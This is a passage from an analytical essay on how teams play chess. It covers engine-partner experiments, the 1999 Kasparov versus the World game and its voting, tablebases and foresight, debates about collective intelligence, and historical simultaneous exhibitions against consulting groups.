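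The oracle needed no training because it had copies of Maia, Leela and the opponent. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, it played out both suggested moves to the end of the game, with the better of the two partners continuing for the team, and chose the move that led to the better result. No real team could do this, since it requires knowing exactly how the opponent will reply. But the oracle gives some idea of how much perfect foresight would help. Choosing between the same two suggestions, it gained about three times as much as the trained manager, though part of that gain came from predicting its own partners' moves rather than the opponent's.

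It also suggests that the team often had good moves available but failed to recognise them. Two ordinary players' suggestions contained enough good moves to score 80 per cent, but the best practical manager scored 54. This fits the prediction that a team's list of moves should improve faster than its choices from the list.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela, raising the opponent's strength to match. At the first step up, the expert and the trained manager each still produced a team that was better than Leela alone, but neither did with the two strongest versions. The oracle still improved on Leela in those cases, though it rarely chose Maia's move. A much weaker partner apparently suggests a few valuable moves among many bad ones, and the manager has to spot them. This might be harder for a trained manager against a new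 opponent, because these managers were trained on games played by one particular pair against one particular opponent.

### Experiments with people

No person took part in the Maia games, but one did in 3-Hirn ("triple brain"), a system the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer first tried in 1985. Two different chess programs each suggested a move, and a human weaker than either program chose between them. According to Sato, the combination played better than both programs. Sato suggests that the programs were good at searching and the human was better at judging a position at a glance, so a weak player could still pick the better of two strong suggestions. The programs of the 1980s had poor judgement by later standards, so the method may no longer work.

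Users of the online forum LessWrong have played informal games of a harder version with human advisers, which they call "Deception Chess". A weak player gets advice from stronger players, some of whom may be lying. The weak player may lose because they misjudged the moves or because they trusted the wrong person, and the games don't separate these causes. An honest team has only the first problem, so these games probably understate how much good advice helps.

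None of this shows how strong a team of, say, three players rated 1800 would be. In 2013 a reader of a paper by Yudkowsky proposed forming teams of two, three and four players with well-established ratings, having them play many games against individuals and against each other, and calculating a rating for each team. The reader added that the teams should practise together first, since the aim is to learn what a team can do at its best. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted their recent chess studies by who was playing, with categories for humans, several types of program, and combinations such as centaurs, but none for several people playing together.

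The time required may be part of the reason. If a team of three gained 50 rating points, about what the teams of engine copies gained, it should score 57 per cent against one of its members. Over 200 games without draws, luck typically moves the score by about 3.5 percentage points, so 200 games would be barely enough to detect the gain. All three people would have to take part in every game, while a program can play that many overnight.

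Foresight would take fewer games to study, because each game contains dozens of moves to predict. Each player could write down the opponent's most likely next move before the team discusses it and agrees on a joint prediction. A few dozen games would give more than a thousand predictions, enough to show whether the team predicted better than its best member and whether any member had predicted the moves that surprised the team.

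## How the World Team played Kasparov in 1999

The World Team's game against Kasparov is the best-documented public game showing how a human team works when it has days to think. It began on 21 June 1999 on a Microsoft gaming website, with Kasparov playing White, and ended four months later when the team resigned after his 62nd move. After fifty moves the position was still a draw with best play. The team lost because of a few votes near the end, and its members left detailed accounts of each of those votes.

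### Rules and numbers

Each side moved once every two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to choose a move, four coaches had 12 hours to write their advice, the public had 18 hours to discuss and vote, and the organisers took 6 hours to check the votes. The team then played whichever move had the most votes, even if most voters had chosen other moves.

The coaches were Étienne Bacrot (16, a grandmaster), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15, the US women's champion) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). Each recommended a move separately. At move 10 Krush persuaded Pähtz to support one of her ideas, and the organisers then asked the coaches not to consult one another. The moderator, grandmaster Danny King, wrote a commentary on every move.

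Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the whole game, but only about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Marko and Haworth (1999), who both helped the team, estimated in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' moves. That leaves perhaps 250 to 500 voters on a typical move who read the game's online forum, where 10 to 20 people did most of the respected analysis. So the forum's readers could decide a close vote, but their preferred move was otherwise unlikely to win unless a coach also recommended it.

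Some of the votes were very bad. According to an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen, 2.4 per cent of the votes on one move were for illegal moves, and moves that experts thought obviously bad sometimes got up to 10 per cent. The bad votes were usually scattered, while the sensible ones gathered on the coaches' recommendations, so the bad votes did little harm, as List and Goodin's plurality result suggests. But the voters were far from independent. One of them, rated a little over 1800, commented on Nielsen's essay that by move 18 he had almost stopped reading the other coaches, because he knew that Krush's move would win the vote.

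### How strong the two sides were

Kasparov was rated 2849 in 2000. Another reader of Nielsen's essay, a tournament player, estimated that he was 300 to 400 points above Krush and about 150 above Alexander Khalifman, the strongest player who regularly helped the team. On that estimate, the Elo formula gives Krush an expected score of 9 to 15 per cent against Kasparov at the board, and Khalifman about 30 per cent. Khalifman belonged to the GM School, a group of grandmasters in St Petersburg that published its own analysis of the game. In August, during the game, he won the world championship of FIDE, the international chess federation. Kasparov held a rival title. Ken Regan, who did much of the team's work on the ending, was an international master, one title below grandmaster, and his forum name included his rating, 2405.

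Kasparov also had help, from the grandmasters Yury Dokhoian and Boris Alterman and a strong engine, Deep Junior. He had as long to think as the team did and could read its forum. The game therefore doesn't show how a team with help would do against a champion playing alone.

### Krush's analysis tree

At first the coaches, the grandmasters and the forum worked separately. Krush connected them by publishing an analysis tree, a branching record of the candidate moves, the likely replies to each, and the answers to those replies. If somebody on the forum found a refutation at the end of one branch, Krush could change the assessment of the move that led there, and everyone else could stop analyzing it. The staff of SmartChess, the company that managed her, helped keep the files up to date. Voters who wanted a reason to follow her recommendation could find it in the tree.

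The GM School and the forum exchanged ideas through the tree. Khalifman found the team's 18th move and sent his analysis to Krush, whose recommendation won the vote by 43 per cent to 35, although the other three coaches preferred a different move. One move later, forum members found a flaw in the GM School's recommendation, and the team played Krush's alternative. From move 10 to move 50, the team played every move she recommended.

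Some of those votes were extremely close. Krush's choice won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14 at move 26, and by 37.69 to 37.11 at move 36. If about 5,000 people voted each time, those margins were roughly 25 and 30 votes. According to Krush's account of the game, *Kasparov Versus the World*, the runner-up at move 36 would have lost by force. Marko and Haworth credit the team's survival partly to "several slices of luck".

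Nielsen concludes that the team became stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best. The reader who estimated the ratings disagreed. He thought Krush and Khalifman made the important contributions and the thousands of others mostly followed. One lost game is too little evidence for Nielsen's claim, but the reader leaves out people such as Regan and the unknown forum members who found important moves in the ending. The team's strength seems to have come from a few dozen contributors rather than from only two or all 50,000.

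The system depended heavily on one person, a schoolgirl named Krush. People on the forum insulted her personally from about move 10, and around move 35 she stopped reading it until team members organised a petition asking her to return. By move 40 she was reading about 20 people's posts, and by move 50 fewer than a dozen. She also resisted the organisers, who thought the game was taking too long and considered having both sides submit several moves at once. Krush believed the team needed the time to coordinate and agree. She warned the organisers that changing the game midway would do lasting damage to its reputation, and decided to withdraw if they went ahead.

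### Engines and a tablebase made to order

The team used engines throughout the middle of the game. One group of volunteers, the Computer Chess Team, divided the analysis among many machines. But the engines of 1999 were of little use in the ending, where each side had a queen and a long series of checks could delay the result beyond what the engines could calculate.

A test after the game shows how limited the engines were in this ending. Peter Karrer, a team member in Switzerland, gave the engine Crafty a position in which he knew of a drawing move. After at least 50 minutes Crafty hadn't considered the move, and Karrer guessed that it would need days or weeks. When he played the move for it and let it run for another 80 minutes, it still evaluated the position as an easy win for White.

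A tablebase doesn't have this problem, because a program builds it backwards from positions where the game is over instead of searching ahead. The team first asked for a tablebase of the exact ending it expected, but that ending had seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, and 1999 computers could manage only six. Even a six-piece ending with a pawn on each side was difficult, because both pawns can become queens, and a program must first solve the resulting ending with two queens on each side.

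*KQQKQQ and the Kasparov-World Game* (Nalimov, Wirth and Haworth, 1999) describes how Eugene Nalimov and Christoph Wirth independently solved this four-queen ending while the game was still going on. Nalimov's program took two days on a server, and Wirth's took five days on a desktop computer. Their results matched across roughly 1.5 billion positions. Karrer found that the new tablebase cut Crafty's analysis time by a quarter, but it was public, and Kasparov downloaded it too. The results were discouraging for the team because the side to move wins about 61 per cent of such positions, although the game never reached four queens.

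Older five-piece tablebases were more useful. At one point they confirmed that more than 120 lines in the team's analysis ended in draws. They also showed how exact the defence had to be. Regan's guide for voters, *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, pointed out that the position after move 50 would be a draw if Black had no pawns. It would still be a draw with Black's king on any of three squares at the edge of the board, but with the king one square further up the edge, Black would lose in 61 moves.

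### The first fifty moves

The team chose an aggressive opening and gave up a rook for a knight and two pawns. Both kings survived the complications that followed, and the players exchanged queens at move 31. Each side then had pawns that no enemy pawn could stop, so both raced to get one to the far end of the board and turn it into a queen. Kasparov gave up his rook for one of the team's new queens, the team lost its knight, and at move 50 both sides had a queen again.

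Kasparov now had one pawn, three steps from becoming a second queen, and the team had two pawns, both further back. The team's main defence was to keep giving check so that Kasparov had no time to push his pawn. Its own pawns could get in the way of those checks, but giving them away was risky because some positions were drawn with both of the team's pawns on the board, lost with only one, and drawn again with neither.

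Karrer finished a six-piece tablebase in November 1999, a month after the game. It covered positions in which the team had lost one of its pawns, on the assumption that pawns would promote only to queens. Seven-piece tablebases, available since 2012, cover the remaining positions and confirm that the position after move 50 was a draw.

### Four votes

In chess notation, 51...b5 means that Black moved a pawn to b5 on move 51. A K or Q before the square means that the king or queen moved there.

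| Black's move | Krush recommended | The vote chose | What tablebases show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Ka1 | b5 | Both moves draw |
| 52 | Kc1 | Kb2 | Both moves draw |
| 54 | b4 | b4 | b4 loses; Qd5 and Qd3 draw |
| 58 | Qf5, posted too late | Qe4 | Both moves lose |

The forum had studied the position at move 51 throughout September and concluded that moving the king into the corner, 51...Ka1, would draw. Krush was so confident that she considered offering Kasparov a draw with the move. Felecan and Pähtz each recommended a different pawn move, and Bacrot sent nothing. *Kasparov vs. the World*, from US Chess, reports that Pähtz's 51...b5 won with 38 per cent of the vote to 34 per cent for 51...Ka1. It attributes the upset partly to Krush posting late, but Regan corrects this in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* (1999). She posted on time for move 51, and the late post was at move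 58. The team could no longer use the defence it had prepared best, but the position was still a draw.

At move 52, the analysts had to start almost from scratch. In about 36 hours, Carter Mobley, Ross Amann and others worked out that 52...Kc1 would hold the draw. In *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, Krush, Regan and Hodges list the reasons it lost the vote. Two coaches recommended 52...Kb2, and only Krush recommended 52...Kc1. King, who was usually neutral, argued strongly against her move. The GM School's website still carried an out-of-date recommendation for 52...Kb2, and several engines slightly preferred that move too. 52...Kb2 narrowly won with 42 per cent of the vote.

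Many team members believed that this mistake had lost the game. Regan's *53. Qe4! Would Have Won More Quickly for Kasparov*, an analysis written after the game, argues that Kasparov could have forced a win with a queen move he didn't play. But the seven-piece tablebases show that 52...Kb2 still drew, though it left the team with a harder defence.

On move 54, the World Team voted for the move that lost the game, and its best analysts supported that choice. Krush recommended 54...b4, giving up a pawn so that Black's queen could start checking, and the voters followed her. Bacrot recommended 54...Qd5 without any supporting analysis, and Felecan and Pähtz recommended 54...Qd3. Either queen move would have drawn. After 54...b4, Kasparov could force mate in 83 moves.

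In *Move 54*, Krush, Regan and Hodges explain how they went wrong. They had been most afraid of Kasparov playing 54.Qf2, and had found that 54...Qd5 loses quickly against it. When he played 54.Qf4 instead, they assumed that 54...Qd5 would lose quickly again, without checking in depth. They compare this to what the psychologist Nikolaus Krogius called a "retained image", an earlier position that stays in a player's mind after the board has changed. Krush's gut feeling was that neither queen move gave Black more than a 30 per cent chance. The pawn sacrifice also came from earlier analysis, of 52...Kc1, where it does draw. In the game, though, Black's king stood in the corner, where it was more exposed than on c1.

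The right answer was hard to demonstrate even after the game. Krush and colleagues concluded that 54...Qd5 drew but 54...Qd3 lost. Regan's update to *Kasparov Versus the World* withdrew the conclusion about 54...Qd3 after another team member found a check that everyone had missed. These analysts made that error with months to work and Karrer's tablebase to consult, so it isn't surprising that they also made one when they had two days.

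Kasparov still had to find the only winning move on each of his 56th, 57th and 58th turns, and he did.

Before the vote on move 58, the analysts had established that 58...Qe4 lost and believed that 58...Qf5 would draw. But the e-mail with Kasparov's latest move didn't reach Krush at the usual time, and she had school tests the next morning, so she went to bed. About three hours before the deadline, her colleague Paul Hodges told the organisers that her advice would be late. She sent it when she got home from school, but Marko and Haworth report that by then no Microsoft staff were available to post it. Voters saw that Bacrot and Pähtz recommended 58...Qe4 and only Felecan recommended 58...Qf5. They chose 58...Qe4 by 49 per cent to 44, and Microsoft didn't repeat the vote.

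Many in the team blamed the e-mail for the defeat. Kasparov replied that 58...Qf5 also lost, and published an analysis with Alterman to prove it. Regan refuted their winning line and announced that the position was a draw. Two weeks later, Karrer's tablebase showed that Regan was right about the error but that White could win another way. In St-Jean's *Kasparov vs The World*, a later forum discussion, another user used a tablebase to confirm that White mates in 79 moves after 58...Qf5. White mates in 40 after 58...Qe4, according to Nalimov and colleagues.

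The team therefore lost no more than a practical chance to draw because of the late e-mail, though the chance was probably real. Kasparov would have had to find a much longer win, and the line he published as proof contained a mistake that would have let Black draw.

### Ballot stuffing

After the vote at move 51, somebody calling himself "Jose Unodos" claimed on the forum to have cast many votes for 51...b5 and described how he had done it. Microsoft replied that nobody had stuffed the ballot and that its investigation had found ballot stuffing to be impossible. Two moves later Martin Sims, a team member, used the same method to vote repeatedly for 53...Qe2, which gives away the queen. The move got nearly 5 per cent of the vote, which according to Krush and colleagues was more than the margin by which 51...b5 had won.

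Sims proved that one person could have changed the result of the vote on move 51, but not that anyone did. Pähtz had recommended 51...b5, and casual players would naturally vote to save a threatened pawn, so the move could have won honestly. Even if Unodos told the truth, his votes didn't turn a draw into a loss.

By move 59 the game was already lost, but the site gave voters no way to resign, and many were angry about the missing recommendation at move 58. A large majority voted for 59...Qe1, which would have given away the queen. Microsoft threw out all the votes for it, including the legitimate ones, and played 59...Kb2 instead. It cited ballot stuffing, which it had earlier called impossible, and later said that stuffing had made a significant difference only at this move. After move 59 Microsoft added an option to resign, which 28 per cent of voters chose at first and 51 per cent chose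 after move 62.

### Finding the move and getting it played

Going by tablebases alone, the team lost because its best analysts chose the wrong move, 54...b4. At moves 51 and 52 the team had voted against those analysts' choices, but the position was still a draw. By move 58 the game was already lost. Changing the voting software or the e-mail would not have corrected Krush's judgement of 54...b4.

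But the earlier votes made that misjudgement much more likely. After 51...Ka1, the team would have been following analysis it had spent weeks preparing, and after 52...Kc1, its king would have been on the square where the pawn sacrifice works. Instead, twice in a row, it had two days to master a new position because it couldn't get its best work adopted. Marko and Haworth trace most such problems to planning and communication: the forum had no official link to the coaches or the voters, and absent coaches had no substitutes.

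At move 54, three of the four coaches recommended a move that draws, so the team had found the right moves but couldn't tell that they were right. At moves 51 and 52, too, a coach had recommended the move the analysts trusted. These are only a few votes, picked out because they went badly, but they fit the prediction that a large team's list of moves will be better than its choices from the list. They also show the danger of relying on a single trusted adviser. Voters made the defence harder by ignoring Krush at moves 51 and 52, then lost the game by following her at move 54.

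## Which of Kasparov's moves the World Team foresaw

The commentary that two World Team members wrote after the game is a better guide to the team's foresight than the result against Kasparov. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) goes through the first 31 moves one at a time, and its second part, *Kasparov Versus the World*, continues to move 50. Both parts often mention what the team had expected, feared or prepared for.

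The commentary is a flawed record of what the team predicted. Krush and Regan were describing their own team, and they already knew what Kasparov had played. Krush worked from diaries and saved e-mails, which helps, but people easily come to believe that they expected whatever happened. The commentary also mixes analysis from the time with later analysis, so a page of variations under one of Kasparov's moves doesn't prove that anybody had looked at the move before he played it.

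### A count of fifty moves

The table sorts Kasparov's first fifty moves by what the commentary reveals about the team's view of each one before he played it.

| The team's view beforehand | Kasparov's moves, by number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Forced, nearly forced, or completing an exchange | 4, 9, 12–14, 17, 22–24, 31, 33, 37, 39, 41–50 | 23 |
| Expected | 1, 2, 18, 21, 25, 28 | 6 |
| Analysed, but not described as expected | 10, 11, 15, 19, 20, 30, 36 | 7 |
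| A surprise, or barely studied | 3, 34, 35 | 3 |
| Unclear | 5–8, 16, 26, 27, 29, 32, 38, 40 | 11 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, Krush and Regan call move 37 the only consistent move, which is close to calling it forced but not quite the same.

The 23 moves in the first row are little use for measuring foresight, because a club player would have predicted most of them. Of the other 27, the team expected at least 6, a match rate of 22 per cent. If it also expected all the unclear ones, the rate would be 63 per cent. Its coverage was between 48 per cent (13 of 27) and 89 per cent. These ranges are too wide to rate the team with any confidence. Two of the six expected moves were also the first two of the game, which anybody who knew Kasparov's habits would have guessed.

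It is unclear whether the team foresaw some of Kasparov's important moves, including 16.a4. (In chess notation, a white move has one dot after its number. N, B and R stand for knight, bishop and rook, and a plus sign means check.) This push of a pawn at the edge of the board spoiled the team's plan for its rook. It also gave Kasparov's own rook a way into the game through a3, a threat that ruled out several black defences over the next few moves. The four coaches recommended four different replies. Krush had concentrated on two moves that turned out to be inferior before an e-mail from Khalifman made her look harder at the one she finally recommended. This suggests that the team hadn't appreciated 16.a4 in advance, though the commentary never calls it a surprise.

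### Where the predictions came from

The team's first surprise was 3.Bb5+, and analysing the position would not have helped to predict it. Krush had expected Kasparov to push his queen's pawn, which would probably have led to the Najdorf, his favourite defence as Black. Kasparov was apparently worried about revealing ideas he was saving for a planned match against Viswanathan Anand, so he gave an early check that he had seldom played. He e-mailed the coaches to ask forgiveness for such an "unattractive" move. The surprise did the team no harm, because the move and the answers to it were well known.

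At move 10, Kasparov had to respond to the team's threat to his knight. Krush had suggested in a public post that he might play 10.Nc2. She was hoping for 10.Nde2, because she had spent over a week studying a new reply to it, 10...Qe6. Kasparov did play 10.Nde2, and joked in a note to the coaches that this was not the square Ms Krush expected. Her post was wrong about his next move, but the team had prepared for the move he played, and its reply was one of the best moves it made all game.

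That reply also led to the team's longest correct forecast. Krush had shown it to her trainers during a tournament in Philadelphia, and one of them, the grandmaster Ron Henley, had suggested Black's 15th move. So they must already have worked through Kasparov's moves 11 to 15, and he went on to play all five. He had a real choice on the first and the last, but the other three were more or less forced.

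A team can foresee a move without understanding it. Before recommending 18...f5, Krush and Khalifman prepared answers to several white replies. When they had finished, Khalifman e-mailed her in some alarm to say that 19.Bg5 was stronger than he had first thought. Kasparov played it. Krush had a reply in mind, but the team found a flaw in the analysis and had to switch to a different reply. The table counts 19.Bg5 as analysed, although the analysis wasn't ready when the team needed it.

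The clearest success was 21.h3, which Kasparov sent with a note that began "As predicted by very smart experts". It was a quiet pawn move that guarded against several tactical threats. Some more obvious moves lost quickly, including taking an undefended pawn with the queen. A weaker team has its best chance of predicting a stronger player in a position like this, where analysis can show that most of the alternatives are bad. The team can expect a strong opponent to avoid those moves without knowing much else about how the opponent thinks.

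Other predictions relied on Kasparov's character. At move 28 he could have repeated moves for a draw. Krush thought he was unlikely to end such a publicised game so tamely, and Kasparov pushed a pawn instead. At move 30, the team had prepared carefully for a complicated fight with the queens still on the board, but Kasparov exchanged them. Krush was sure he did so because he thought the team was more likely to make a mistake in a technical ending. The team did make one, 24 moves later.

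### Why 35.Kh1 was hard to see

The World Team's serious trouble began when Kasparov played 34.Bf4, offering to exchange bishops. The team's analysts had spent most of their effort on 34.Kf2. They didn't want to exchange, so they moved their bishop away with check, and Kasparov moved his king into the corner.

*Kasparov Versus the World* reports that 35.Kh1 made all but one paragraph of the team's preparation useless. Krush was so surprised that she wondered whether Microsoft had sent her the wrong move.

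Kasparov was in check and had only five legal moves. Two of them blocked the check but lost material, and the other three moved his king to g2, h1 or h2. The team had concentrated on g2 because players usually bring the king towards the middle when few pieces are left, since it is then fairly safe and can help in the fight. The team also had a dangerous pawn on the far side of the board, and it expected Kasparov's king to walk across and stop it. In the corner, on h1, the king could neither stop that pawn nor help its own pawns forward.

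Kasparov was racing to push his g- and h-pawns before the team could turn its own pawn into a queen, and a single lost move could decide the result. Moving his king to h1 left g1 free for his rook and avoided the drawbacks of the other two squares. On g2, the king would have blocked the g-file, where he wanted the rook, and Black's knight could have captured the bishop on f4 with check. On h2, the king would have been on the same diagonal as that bishop, and Black's bishop could have pinned the bishop to the king.

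These advantages take a long time to appear. In one line, Black's knight captures the bishop on move 39. Since the capture isn't check, Kasparov can push his pawn to within one square of queening, and his rook reaches g1 on move 43 to help it promote. To understand 35.Kh1, an analyst had to look eight moves ahead and then notice that the same line fails with the king on another square. People who had already decided that the king belonged in the middle understandably didn't try.

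Only Regan had tried to anticipate the move. Felecan had suggested that Kasparov might play 35.Kh2, to avoid checks and keep the g-file open. Regan took up this idea but considered 35.Kh1 instead, and the day before the move arrived he e-mailed Henley, a friend since they played junior chess in the 1970s. In the only paragraph of the e-mail that survives, he showed briefly and correctly that Black would lose if both sides pushed their pawns in the most natural way.

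So whether the team had covered the move depends on whether an idea in one private e-mail, which most members had never seen, counts as the team's. Krush couldn't discuss the new move on the forum because the coaches received Kasparov's moves before the public did, and the rules forbade her to reveal them. On the first night, the only people in a team of thousands working on the move were Krush, Henley and two SmartChess analysts, David Koval and Paul Hodges. They started from Regan's paragraph and became convinced that Black could still push the b-pawn.

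The team survived the next two moves by avoiding the obvious replies. Regan had already shown that pushing the pawn again at move 36 would lose, so the team brought its king forward with 36...Kd5. After 37.g5, Black needed to get the knight in front of Kasparov's pawns, but a black pawn on e7 was in its way. The team moved that pawn one square, with 37...e6, which cleared the route and kept open the diagonal on which Black's bishop guarded h8, where one of Kasparov's pawns could become a queen. Moving the pawn two squares would also have cleared the route, but it would have blocked that diagonal.

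After the game, Kasparov said that 35...Ne5, a move the team had hardly considered, would have drawn. The analysts had feared that he would answer 37...e6 with 38.Rd1, and after much work they thought they had a defence, beginning with 38...Ke4. Regan later found that this defence loses. White's winning line runs to move 50 and ends in a position that Black loses only because it is Black's turn to move.

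The World Team foresaw Kasparov's strongest move, which counts as a success in a tally of foreseen moves, but it misjudged what would happen after it. Kasparov played 38.h6 instead, so the team never had to use its faulty defence.

### The moves that surprised Kasparov

Marko and Haworth report that some of the World Team's moves surprised Kasparov too, including 10...Qe6. Krush had found the move while looking at positions on a pocket chess set, and nobody had played it before in a recorded game. Kasparov called it "a great move". Danny King said afterwards that Kasparov had underestimated it, so he may have seen that the move was possible without realising how good it was.

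Krush and Regan say that 18...f5 also surprised Kasparov, though they were his opponents and their word is the only evidence. Kasparov's queen was attacking two black pawns, and the forum was debating three ways to respond. Khalifman suggested a fourth, 18...f5, which moved the more valuable pawn out of danger and let Kasparov take the other.

The evidence is better for 37...e6, because Kasparov said he had overlooked how well it defended. He called his next move, 38.h6, his "reserve" line. Krush and Regan presume that he had originally meant to play 38.Rd1. If so, the surprise may have saved the team, because 38.Rd1 would have beaten the defence it had prepared.

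The team and Kasparov were each surprised three times that we know of, but that doesn't mean they predicted each other equally well, because the commentary covers the team's expectations move by move and Kasparov's only occasionally. He may have foreseen nearly everything else, or he may have been surprised many more times without mentioning it.

Still, these three cases matter because the team's moves were good. A weak player can surprise a champion with a strange mistake, but on these moves the team saw something in the position that Kasparov had missed or undervalued. That is usually how a stronger player surprises a weaker one, so even a player who is stronger overall can be the weaker one for a move or two.

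### What Kasparov read and who helped him

Kasparov could be surprised even though he was reading the team's forum. In a public online chat five days after the game, somebody asked him whether he had read the team's comments. He replied that of course he had followed the discussion and used it to his advantage, and defended this by saying that he needed an advantage. His joke about 10.Nde2 fits this account, because it shows that within the first three weeks he or one of his helpers had seen Krush's prediction, which she had posted on both the forum and the SmartChess website.

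Kasparov may also have read Regan's guide to the queen ending. In *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, Regan notes that a remark Kasparov made around move 58 resembled something in the guide. But he adds that the two may just have been thinking in the same terms, which could easily happen when strong players study the same ending.

It is harder to establish how much Kasparov gained from reading the team's analysis. He could see which of his possible moves the team feared and which it had neglected, and he repeatedly avoided the lines it had prepared best. The team had worked hardest on 30.Qf8, 34.Kf2 and 35.Kg2, and he played something else each time. At move 40 he avoided another line for which it had a defence ready. A player looking for gaps in the team's analysis would be expected to do this. But 35.Kh1 was a strong move whatever the team had prepared, and he played 21.h3 knowing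 that the team had predicted it.

Kasparov's reading also makes the team's predictions harder to judge, because he could choose a different move after seeing what they expected. A low match rate might mean that the predictions helped him, even if they were good guesses when the team made them. A fair test would have kept the predictions secret until he moved.

The forum could also have misled Kasparov. Its discussion of 38.Rd1 included a detailed defence, and the mistake in that defence took a long time to find. Whether he relied on that defence when he chose 38.h6 is pure speculation.

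Kasparov also couldn't learn everything he wanted to know from the forum. Khalifman and Krush exchanged ideas by e-mail, including 18...f5. And when two moves were almost level in the voting, even somebody who had read every post couldn't have known which would win, because the team hadn't settled on one.

Kasparov also had help. He sometimes consulted the grandmasters Dokhoian and Alterman, so one of them may have been the first to think of 35.Kh1 or any other strong move. His engine, Deep Junior, found the forced mate in 28 that he announced with his last move. In his book on the game, written with King, he praised one of his advisers for knowing when to use the computer and when to ignore it. The engine was less helpful earlier in the ending. Marko and Haworth estimate that if the team had chosen the tougher defence at move 58, Kasparov would have had to play about 15 moves before Deep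 Junior could detect that he was winning.

Although Kasparov could read much of the team's analysis, he seems to have misunderstood who was behind it. He suggested that "Irina Krush" was a group of strong grandmasters working in secret, and he came to see the game as a contest with SmartChess. Krush denied this. She did consult her two trainers and sometimes Khalifman, but she wrote that if her name stood for anyone else, it was the people on the forum. The strongest regular analysts there were Regan and the Finnish player Antti Pihlajasalo, both international masters.

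### Did the team pool its thinking well or badly?

People have drawn two very different conclusions about groups from this game. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used it as evidence that human brains combine poorly. The paper is about how quickly a machine intelligence might improve itself, which depends partly on how much a large human population can achieve by working together. He estimated that the 5,000 voters on a typical move had about 10^18 synapses (connections between brain cells) in total, but they lost to Kasparov, who had about 10^14.

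He accepted the team had played far better than its best individual members. He also expected readers to find the comparison unfair, since most of the voters weren't good enough to contribute much. But he thought this was typical of human groups. People can't copy a skill from one head to another, and they have to explain their ideas in words. If one of Kasparov's opponents understood a position deeply, they couldn't give a hundred others the same understanding so that each could explore a different variation.

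Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's forum, while the team had no access to his thinking. He wrote that this weakened the evidence "substantially".

Even without the footnote, the comparison of synapses exaggerates the mismatch, because most voters contributed no analysis that others saw. If about 30 people did the serious work for the team, against Kasparov and his two grandmasters, the team had ten times as many brains, not 5,000 times as many. That is still a large advantage, but losing with it is much less remarkable.

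A single defeat is also weak evidence about the team's strength. If the team had been as strong as Kasparov, and half of all games between them ended in draws, it would have lost a quarter of them. If it had been 300 rating points weaker and never won, the Elo formula implies it would have lost about 70 per cent. So a loss is only about three times as likely for the weaker team. The team also played Black, which is a slight disadvantage and makes losing even less informative.

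Yudkowsky's point about communication has more support. Regan's paragraph on 35.Kh1 was in one inbox while most of the team was preparing for another move. But chess analysis is easier to share than most kinds of thinking, because a player who finds a refutation can write down the exact moves for anybody to replay. This worked well for the team's 26th move, 26...f4. A forum member called "Yasha" suggested it, other members worked on the variations, and Henley spent a night solving the ones that worried Krush. She wasn't sure she would have had the confidence to recommend the move without his solutions. Judgement is harder to pass on, so Krush couldn't give the voters her sense of which positions were dangerous, and at move 54 that sense was wrong.

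Nielsen drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the game. He saw it as convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond the ability of any of their members. He found the team's performance more impressive because Kasparov could watch the team think. Kasparov's praise fits this view. In Microsoft's announcement of the result, he said that the proficiency of the "collective world team" had highly impressed him. But this was a press release for an event he had helped start, so he had good reason to be generous.

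The best evidence for Nielsen's view is that the team's important ideas came from different people. Krush found 10...Qe6, Khalifman found 18...f5, Yasha suggested 26...f4, and Regan saw the point of 35.Kh1 before Kasparov played it. Probably none of them would have found all four alone. The coverage formula predicts this advantage for a group.

Each idea began with one person, and a small group usually checked it, so these examples show little contribution from the thousands who only voted. Nielsen's stronger claim, that no member could have done as well alone, is also untested. Khalifman would have been much stronger alone with two days for every move and an engine to check his analysis than he was at the board. Nobody arranged such a game, so we cannot say how much of the team's strength came from its numbers rather than its time and computers.

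## Results of other games of many against one

The 1999 game lasted four months, but most games between one master and several people consulting were over in an evening. They were part of simultaneous exhibitions, in which a master walks from table to table and makes one move at each board. Each opponent usually plays alone, but organisers sometimes put several people at a board and let them agree on their moves. A few of these events were large enough to compare with ordinary exhibitions. Nobody seems to have recorded which moves the groups expected, so the comparison can measure the gap in playing strength but not how well the groups anticipated the master.

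### Champions against groups

On 12 February 1931 José Raúl Capablanca, world champion until 1927, played 200 people in 50 groups of four at a New York armory. Bill Wall (2020), in *Jose Raul Capablanca (1888-1942)*, reports that Capablanca won 28 games, drew 16 and lost 6. His score was 72 per cent, which the Elo formula converts to an advantage of 164 points. Over 50 games, luck typically moves a score like this by about five percentage points either way, so the advantage could easily have been 120 or 210 points.

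Alexander Alekhine, who had taken the title from Capablanca, played 50 groups of four in the same armory in November 1932. Fischer Newspaper Archives' *The Gift of Chess* (2024) reprints a newspaper column about the event. Alekhine played from 3:30 p.m. until 4:05 the next morning, when Columbia University's team drew the last game. He scored 74 per cent, close to Capablanca's result.

The table lists four more exhibitions against groups. The figures for Alekhine in Paris come from Wall's *Alexander Alekhine (1892-1946)* (2020), and those for Budapest from the chess historian Edward Winter.

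| Master, place and year | Groups | People per group | Won, drawn, lost | Master's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abonyi, Budapest, 1928 | 105 | about 3 | 79, 20, 6 | 85% |
| Capablanca, New York, 1931 | 50 | 4 | 28, 16, 6 | 72% |
| Alekhine, Paris, 1932 | 60 | 5 | 37, 17, 6 | 76% |
| Capablanca, Havana, 1932 | 66 | 5 | 46, 16, 4 | 82% |
| Alekhine, New York, 1932 | 50 | 4 | 30, 14, 6 | 74% |
| Capablanca, Havana, 1937 | 70 | 5 | 50, 14, 6 | 81% |

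István Abonyi has the best score in the table, although he was always a much weaker player than the other two. This is more likely because his opponents were weaker than because his groups were smaller. Weaker opponents probably also explain why groups of five in Havana did worse against Capablanca than groups of four had done in New York.

### How much consulting was worth

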